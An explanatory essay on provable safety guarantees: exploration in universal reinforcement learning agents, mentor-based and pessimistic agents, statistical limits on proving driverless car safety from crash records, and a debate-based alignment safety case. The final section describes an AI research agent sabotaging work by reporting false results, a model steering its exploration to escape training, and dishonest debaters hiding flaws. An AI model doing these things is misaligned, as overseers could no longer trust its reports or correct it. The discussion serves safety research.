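Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Playing "down" 29 times in a row loses about an eighth of the maximum possible value, so a strongly optimal agent must stop doing this after some step T. But in an otherwise identical environment, 29 "downs" in a row after step T lead to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never plays that sequence, so its value stays about 0.25 below the best. The argument doesn't rule out random policies, because they can keep trying such sequences forever with a probability that tends to 0.

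Deterministic policies can achieve weak asymptotic optimality with ordinary discounting, at least in deterministic environments. They cannot do so if the discount weight of step k is 1/(k(k+1)), because the agent's horizon then grows in proportion to its age, so any exploration long enough to be informative takes up a fixed share of its lifetime.

No computable policy achieves even the weak version of asymptotic optimality. An environment can calculate a computable policy's action probabilities and reward only the action that the policy is least likely to take. With two actions, the agent then gets at most half of the available reward on average.

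### How the optimal agents explore

Thompson sampling starts with a prior probability for each environment on a list that includes the true one. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The probability of the true environment never tends to 0, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also draws false environments in which it could earn more reward, and it tests them by acting as if they were true.

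Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that a Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. They describe this as a weaker form of PAC without a convergence rate, and think a rate is unlikely to exist for such a large class of environments.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In one counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, but a detour of two unrewarded steps might lead to something better from some unknown time on, so the agent must keep testing it. If the detour is in fact worthless, the best move after its first step is to turn back, but the agent has already committed to the second. At γ = 0.99, this raises the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to at least 0.005 infinitely often.

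Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieve the strong version with an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. At each step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is the m-step plan that Inq expects to change its beliefs most. Inq takes the next step of an expedition with probability proportional to that expected change, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). Otherwise it takes the action that looks best for reward.

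The prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so Inq can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring tends to 0. Eventually, even the most informative expedition would yield almost no information. Inq's predictions for every possible plan over the next m steps must therefore be nearly correct, so it can pick a nearly optimal plan. This proof requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing, which a fixed discount factor γ provides.

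The caps show how little the proof guarantees at any particular time. For a six-step expedition, the cap is 1/252 per step, and Inq must choose to explore six times in a row to complete it. The probability of that is at most one in 2.6 × 10¹⁴, although Inq may happen to take the same actions for other reasons.

Both agents maintain explicit models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for AIQI, which predicts only the future reward that follows each action. Its gap eventually stays below a chosen ε. The proof requires the agent's candidate predictors to include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on the agent's own behavior. AIQI explores by picking random actions at a constant rate τ.

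### Two unlabelled buttons

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. The agent has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other moves the agent permanently to a state where the reward is 0. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped.

As with the corridor and its twin, the agent can only guess at first. One press shows which button is safe, but without a reset that press may destroy all future reward. The agent's expected loss over 1,000 steps is therefore about 500 or more in at least one of the two environments, and it grows in proportion to the length of the run.

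An agent could press a button at random and keep pressing it if it gives reward. From the second step on, its value equals the best possible value. Both are 1 if the first press was safe and 0 if it was fatal, since no policy can get any reward from inside the trap. The agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments.

Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can meet their definition of asymptotic optimality and still ruin itself. They consider this unavoidable for learning algorithms, including PAC algorithms for arbitrary finite MDPs, in environments where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and colleagues go further and say that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden reward.

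### The destruction theorem

In the two-button example, an agent that survives its first press can stop exploring, because it already gets the largest possible reward. Suppose instead that the safe button pays 0.9. If any computable environment is possible, the other button might pay 1 forever from the next press on, however badly it has performed before. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent which takes all such possibilities seriously will eventually be ruined, under three conditions:

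- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- Its actual environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1.
- Destruction remains accessible. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a particular computable policy, followed for k steps, would destroy the agent with probability at least ε.

The agent then destroys itself with probability 1. More generally, the theorem shows that any event either happens or stops being accessible. If destruction stops being accessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents when the dangerous situation occurs in a positive fraction of all steps.

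The main step of the proof shows that the agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it tries some action in a recurring situation only 10 times and then stops. Consider an environment identical to the real one until the 11th try, after which every reward is 1. The agent never makes that try, so it sees the same data and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, one more try would be worth 1, while the agent's value stays below 1 by a fixed amount, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. An induction extends the argument from single actions to sequences of any length.

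The agent must therefore also try the sequence that can destroy it infinitely often. If each try destroys it with probability at least ε, it survives j separate tries with probability at most (1−ε)^j, which tends to 0. This is the same calculation as for missing a rare event, but here the agent survives only if the event never happens.

The theorem is asymptotic, like the guarantee it is used to criticise, and doesn't specify when ruin will occur. Suppose the agent presses a fatal button with probability 1/t at step t. If it is alive after step 1,000, its chance of surviving to step 1,000,000 is 0.1%. If each press instead has only a 0.1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving that long is 99.3%. Constant exploration is much more dangerous. With two buttons and τ = 0.01, AIQI presses each button with probability at least 0.005 per step, so it has at least a 99.3% chance of pressing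 the fatal one within 1,000 steps.

### Where the theorem might not apply

No computable policy meets the first condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover any agent that anyone could build. It also may not apply to an agent that is optimal only in a smaller class of environments, because that class may exclude the imagined environment with the hidden reward. Designers who know that nothing good lies beyond a cliff, for example, can exclude environments that have a reward there. But the mechanism doesn't depend on uncomputable agents. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase, such as the usual form of Q-learning, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

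The condition about heaven depends on how designers scale the rewards. If the scaling lets an agent earn nearly the maximum forever, the agent could stop exploring, although Cohen and colleagues say this would amount to freezing its policy. They also say that the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020 explore dangerously even where a heaven is accessible. They count Thompson sampling among these agents and class it as weakly optimal, whereas Leike and colleagues proved that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal.

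"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. A chess program can't destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. They have in mind agents with wide powers in the real world, where an agent that lost every way to destroy itself would have lost much of its ability. But because the definition requires a fixed ε, destruction also becomes formally inaccessible if engineers keep improving an agent's safeguards so that the risk of each dangerous action tends to 0, and "well protected" would describe that agent better.

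The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, so it explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward. In one of the paper's examples, a known action gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 afterwards. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent initially assigns probability one half to the date never coming. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it is worthwhile. After a failed try at step 100, the agent's probability that the date will never come is at least 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. This ends the risk from exploration, but the agent may miss a large reward forever.

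### Environments that allow recovery

Asymptotic optimality does limit total loss if every mistake is repairable. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if, for large t, an agent that follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one does almost as well from then on as an agent that was optimal all along. In such environments, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step tends to 0. The proof gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the loss after any given number of steps.

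Recoverability is a strong assumption. With a fixed γ, the horizon never grows, so recovery has to keep getting faster as the agent ages. Even a machine that always takes 10 steps to repair fails this condition. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest a discount function whose horizon grows, with weight e^(−√t)/√t at step t. At step 10,000, 99% of the remaining weight is on roughly the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000 it is on roughly the next 9,200. Their proof for Thompson sampling covers this discount function, but the proof for Inq doesn't.

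### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning keeps the traps but adds an advisor who can act for the agent. In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that destroy long-run value, and must choose a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. The agent starts with N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, all with finitely many states and actions. It uses a form of Thompson sampling, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates. In the two-button example, the agent learns which button is safe by delegating once.

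This agent has a finite-time guarantee. For an effective horizon of L = 1/(1−γ) steps, its total regret is at most on the order of L^(3/4), and it delegates on the order of L^(1/4) times. If L = 1,000,000 and we ignore factors that depend on the problem, the regret is at most about 32,000, or 3% of the maximum, with about 32 delegations. Those factors can be large, since the regret bound grows with N^(3/2). For the two buttons, the full bound guarantees regret below 1% of the maximum only for horizons above about 10¹⁰ steps, even if we leave out its unspecified constant. The engineer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

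*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable, both the regret and the rate of asking can tend to 0.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent asks for help when its current state is unlike anything it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar states. They measure regret against the mentor, who may be suboptimal. Over T steps, both regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than T. This is again a finite-time guarantee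 for a T fixed in advance, but it weakens quickly as n, the number of values describing a state, increases. Regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to 0.1 per step takes 10,000 steps for n = 1 and 10²² for n = 10.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) also propose an agent, Mentee, for arbitrary computable environments. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the limit, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to 0. Neither result comes with a convergence rate. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, so a wrong generalisation can still destroy Mentee when it acts for itself.

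In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid, about a fifth of the cells were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, an approximation of Mentee earned more on average than Inq, Thompson sampling, a third asymptotically optimal agent and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but the comparison was unfair because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were.

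### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also guard against mistakes in the agent's own decisions. Their agent collects the environments it considers most probable until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments. It defers to a mentor at random, more often when the mentor might do much better, and it always defers when every option has a worst-case value of 0.

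The safety proof reverses the idea behind the destruction theorem. For any event E that has never happened, consider an environment identical to the true one until E happens, after which every reward is 0. No data can count against this environment before E happens, so its probability stays at a constant fraction c of the true environment's. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps it in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. With w as the true environment's prior probability, the agent never causes E for the first time with probability at least

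1 − (1−β)/(c·w).

This bound covers the agent's whole lifetime. The designers don't have to be able to describe E, but some program must be able to recognise it from the history within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee about reward is only asymptotic. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring tends to 0.

To use the bound, an engineer needs lower limits on c and w, much as earlier guarantees required p_min. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a natural prior for an environment described by a 100-bit program, 1−β must be below 10⁻³¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first to collect data that would raise the probability of the true environment. That helps with w but not with c, since no data from before E can separate the two environments.

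The agent is also intractable except with very simple sets of models. At a high enough β, it probably won't be the first to cause any unprecedented event, whether harmful or useful. It can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

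A pessimistic agent still needs a trustworthy mentor, because the bound excludes events that the mentor causes. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognise the danger. Letting the mentor act may therefore be safer than asking the mentor to veto the agent's plans. But an advisor who makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 decisions would still have about a 3% chance of ruining the agent over 32 delegations, and Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such an advisor.

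## Driverless cars: what a finite record of operation can show

Driverless taxis can also make irreversible mistakes. In an unusual situation, a taxi can ask a remote human for information, somewhat as Kosoy's agent asks its advisor, but no theorem covers this arrangement. Any value for p_min in city traffic would be a guess. However, engineers can count miles and crashes to bound how often a fixed policy fails in the conditions where it has driven.

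### Three divided by n

Treat each mile as an independent trial in which the car fails with probability p. It completes n miles without a failure with probability (1−p)^n, or about e^(−pn) for small p. The largest p that gives a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.003. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. This doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was beforehand. The calculation doesn't require p_min, because it only puts an upper bound on the failure rate per mile and doesn't show that the car will never fail.

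In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to deaths on US roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

If k people have died, the largest expected number of deaths m that is compatible with the record satisfies

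e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

Dividing m by the human death rate gives the miles needed:

| Deaths | m | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |

Each row applies only if the tester chose the mileage in advance. Suppose a tester plans to drive 275 million miles, but extends the test to 435 million after one death and to 578 million after two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers then has a 9.4% chance of passing at some point, instead of 5%. Kueffner and colleagues' confidence sequences address this problem of repeated checks.

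A safer fleet can also fail the test. If its death rate is 20% below the human rate, it has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement would require about 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement would require 215 billion.

### Waymo's record

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the first of these mileages. By its own figures, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator, regardless of fault, and compares the total with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

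The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human benchmark as known.

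| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Errors in the benchmark are probably a bigger worry than chance, but only large errors would reverse these results. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. For serious injuries, the interval would include zero improvement only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

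Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed articles, including a 2025 analysis of 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, published an independent analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%.

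The count of 64 gives an interval of about 59% to 75% for the reduction, but the result also depends on which Waymo crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had included twice as many, the reduction would have been 36%. The reduction also varied by city and was only 35% in San Francisco, although Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses don't contradict each other, because they cover different outcomes and periods, but a single percentage for "safer than humans" would hide the difference.

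The human benchmark also includes old cars, but this explains very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all human drivers, and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars.

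All these rates rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. Its results also suggest that driverless cars do especially well at intersections and in avoiding single-vehicle crashes. But without mileage it can't show that they crash less often overall.

The comparison misses some harm because Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. It does this because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, describes one such crash. A Waymo that wasn't yet qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

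### Too few miles to compare deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. At least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital.

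Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% upper limit of 2.3. At the 2013 human rate, about three people would have died over this distance, so the record is compatible with a fleet much safer than human drivers or a more dangerous one.

In both crashes, somebody else ran into the Waymo from behind. Excluding these crashes would leave a record with no deaths and an upper limit of 1.10, almost exactly the human rate. But a fair comparison would then also exclude human drivers' crashes that somebody else caused. If that halved the human rate, the fleet would need 550 million miles without a death for its upper limit to match.

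The RAND comparison also mismatches units, which makes a driverless fleet look worse. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Similarly, the human rate of 1.09 counts each death once over everybody's miles, while a count for Waymo includes every death in its crashes with other vehicles but only Waymo's own miles. Waymo notes that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Multiplying the human rate by 1.8 would reduce the requirement to 153 million miles with no deaths, or 321 million with two. The right factor for deaths is probably smaller, since many fatal crashes involve a single vehicle. Even with a factor of 1.8, 271.3 million miles with two deaths are too few to settle the question.

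Human driving also changes. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. Against that rate, a fleet with two deaths needs 617 million miles to show that its death rate is lower. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it could meet that requirement in under two years if no one else died in a crash with one of its cars. Even if its true death rate is 80% below the human rate, the chance of no further deaths in that time is only about one half.

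### Are miles independent trials?

The 3/n limit applies to the average risk over the miles driven, even if some miles are more dangerous than others. But it requires that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and cars that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stopped in the road, some on freeways. This seems to have caused several crashes.

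Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse trials that may depend on each other. They write X for the probability that a trial fails and Λ for the probability that a trial fails if the one before it failed. If each trial depends only on the one before, n trials all succeed with probability of about e^(−nX(1−Λ)). The 95% limit on X after a clean record is then

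3 / (n(1−Λ)).

For Λ = 0.9, showing the same failure rate takes ten times as many trials without a failure. Failures come in bursts of ten on average, so at a given failure rate the bursts are rarer and a test is more likely to miss them. The calculation would be invalid for a system that chose when to fail.

The limit also applies only to the mix of roads and weather in the record. If 1% of 275 million clean miles were in heavy rain, the limit for heavy rain would be 109 deaths per 100 million miles, 100 times the overall limit. There is almost no evidence for snow, since Waymo's cities in this comparison get hardly any. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

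Waymo (2026) responds that its results stayed similar when it added airports and a new city, Atlanta. This is some evidence that its driving generalises to new places, at least for injury crashes, which happen often enough there to measure. It is weak evidence about snow or freeways, which may cause different kinds of failure.

### New software

Waymo's totals combine crashes from every software version it has used without a human driver. The company defends this by noting that safety researchers often pool data from different versions, or even different manufacturers, to measure a technology's effect, and that splitting the data reduces statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done for road safety so far, but it is less useful for judging the version now on the road. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability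 claim only if they use the same version of the software.

Suppose Waymo released new software every month and counted only the miles since the latest release. After a month with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the human rate. But a month would be enough to detect a large improvement in injury crashes. Over the same miles, human drivers would have about 63 and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have about 11, which implies a reduction of at least 69%.

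Pooling data across releases can also hide a bad one. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes to a total of 183. An update can also fix one failure and cause another. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped on top of her and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have responded by making its own cars more cautious about moving after a crash. In November 2025, a Waymo ran over a teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

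Engineers can apply evidence from an old version to a new one if they can bound how much worse the new one could be. If the new version can at most double the death rate, 275 million miles without a death in the old version limit the new rate to 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles. The factor of two is hard to justify, because a small change to a learned policy may alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to test.

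Zhao, Robu, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, instead model the trend across updates. They fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data on when human drivers took over. They consider such models useful for planning tests if engineers regularly check and recalibrate the predictions. Whatever the trend, the next update could still be worse than the last.

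### Very low failure rates

Software engineers discussed these limits long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which are typically required to fail at most once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one system.

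Butler and Finelli argued that running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote does not avoid this problem. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But they objected that programmers may make the same mistakes, and that testing whether the programs fail independently would take as long as testing the whole system.

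Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours with probability

t / (t + s).

A system that has run without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running as long again without one. Someone who wants 99% confidence that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures needs to have seen 99,000 hours without one. They found that evidence other than testing, such as the quality of the development process, couldn't justify such extreme claims either.

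Human drivers' safety record is a much easier standard than that of aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, so a large taxi fleet can approach that many hours.

### Adding prior argument to the record

Treating every failure rate as equally plausible leaves out what engineers know about a car's design. But an engineer who writes down a complete prior distribution may include optimistic assumptions without noticing. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief and, of the priors that fit it, uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system. Zhao and colleagues apply this method to driverless cars.

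Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that the death rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate. Let θ be this confidence, ε the hundredth of the human rate and p the human rate itself. For a clean record, the worst prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the remainder just above p. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the death rate is at most p after n clean miles is then

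θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1−θ)e^(−pn)).

With θ = 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ = 0.5 it takes 273 million miles, so the prior argument barely reduces the mileage needed, and with θ = 0.1 it takes 476 million.

After 275 million miles without a death, the assessor who began with 90% confidence would have 99.4%. One death in those miles would make it 14%, even if the assessor could rule out rates below one death per 100 billion miles. Without such a lower limit, the confidence would be zero, because the worst prior would put the 90% on a rate of exactly zero, which the death disproves. These drops are large, but the assessor began by believing that the car was probably 100 times safer than a human driver, and a death so early is strong evidence against that.

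The method makes the prior argument explicit, but someone still has to justify the 90%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most established methods of gaining assurance in software. A strong prior argument would therefore help learned policies most, but it is also hardest to make for them.

### Less severe events and simulation

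Minor events happen often enough to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. If deaths were a fixed share of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would imply an 82% reduction in deaths.

The share isn't fixed, however. Waymo has cut injury crashes between vehicles at intersections by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes by only 48%, and rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. About 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% of Waymo's, which suggests that counting injuries understates the improvement in severe outcomes. But a rare fault, such as stopping on a freeway, could cause several deaths while hardly changing the number of minor injuries.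 To extrapolate from injuries to deaths, an engineer needs a reason to think the car has no such fault.

Simulation can supply far more miles, including dangerous ones. *TeraSim* (2025) simulated ordinary traffic and tested Autoware Universe, a publicly available driving program, in about 6,000 runs. The program crashed 0.00416 times per mile, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Simulation quickly exposes problems in a program this bad. But the program received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the test could not reveal crashes caused by failing to detect an object.

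For a much safer car, engineers can make rare hazards more frequent in the simulator and then give the resulting crashes less weight. If a hazard occurs once in 100 million miles on real roads but once in 100 simulated miles, each crash it causes in the simulator counts as one millionth of a crash. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the figure for real roads. If the hazard is actually ten times as common there, the estimated number of crashes it causes will be a tenth of the true number, however many miles the engineers simulate.

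Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it avoids many human mistakes. But the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it can't show how often the software would cause a fatal crash that a human driver would have avoided.

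## Training by debate: an asymptotic guarantee inside a safety case

Crash counts work for taxis because anyone can recognise a crash. But when an AI system does research that its developers can't fully check, they may be unable to recognise its failures and so can't count them. For such systems, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has sketched a safety argument that relies partly on a theorem about the end point of training.

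### Between testing and full verification

Since May 2025, the institute's alignment team has used the term "asymptotic guarantee" for a proof that a training process produces a system that meets some specification, provided the process has enough resources, such as accurate human judgments, training time and network capacity. The proof doesn't specify how much is enough, so the team combines it with evidence that a particular training run has converged. Unlike the limit theorems for Q-learning or reachability, such a guarantee usually leaves a small error rate ε even at the end of training.

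*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains why the team wants something between testing and full verification. Tests can't cover every case in advance, and many tasks have no reliable labels to test against. Full verification would require a proof that the model meets its specification on every input, which seems too hard. The middle option is to prove something about the end point of training and collect data suggesting that training has reached it. This is less demanding than full verification and covers more than tests do.

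### Four claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training by debate in 2018. One AI system answers a question, another looks for flaws in the answer, and a human judge decides who wins. The debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic disputes the output of one function, then one step inside it, then the behaviour of a library that this step uses. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed.

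Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety case around this method for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch mainly considers the risk that the agent sabotages research, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

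| Claim | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that efficient debaters can reach one, and evidence that these debaters have |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small share ε′ of questions | A proof about the debate rules, and evidence about human judges |
| The error rate stays below a slightly larger ε during deployment | Continued training |
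| An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of what the agent could do in its datacentre |

At an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its policy. The asymptotic argument supports only part of the second claim. Since nobody can check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process in which every argument and counterargument is followed to its end and a judge evaluates each final point. A theorem can show that debate at equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as this process, but not that the process itself gives true answers. A debater might use a word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch would miss it. Judges may also share biases, which more training would not average out.

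The first claim rests mostly on evidence. Developers can observe that the reward has stopped rising, but policy gradient methods can stay near a bad policy for an extremely long time even though they are proven to converge. A model might also steer its own exploration so that training never reinforces certain behaviour. Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to rule this out, and conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

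### A flaw that nobody can find

Early debate rules allowed a dishonest debater to win with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a number is prime when the number is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent can only guess which range to dispute. If each disputed range is divided into ten again, the opponent has one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly in all of the first five rounds.

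Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The estimator's error is the gap between this probability and the one implied by its next set of probabilities or, in the last round, by a human judgment. The prover receives a reward in proportion to the error if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one.

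In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are correct on average, so a prover that can't locate the factor can't expect to gain by disputing them. The prover also receives a reward at the start if the estimator gives its answer a high probability. The estimator can determine that the number isn't prime, so the prover gets almost no reward for claiming that it is.

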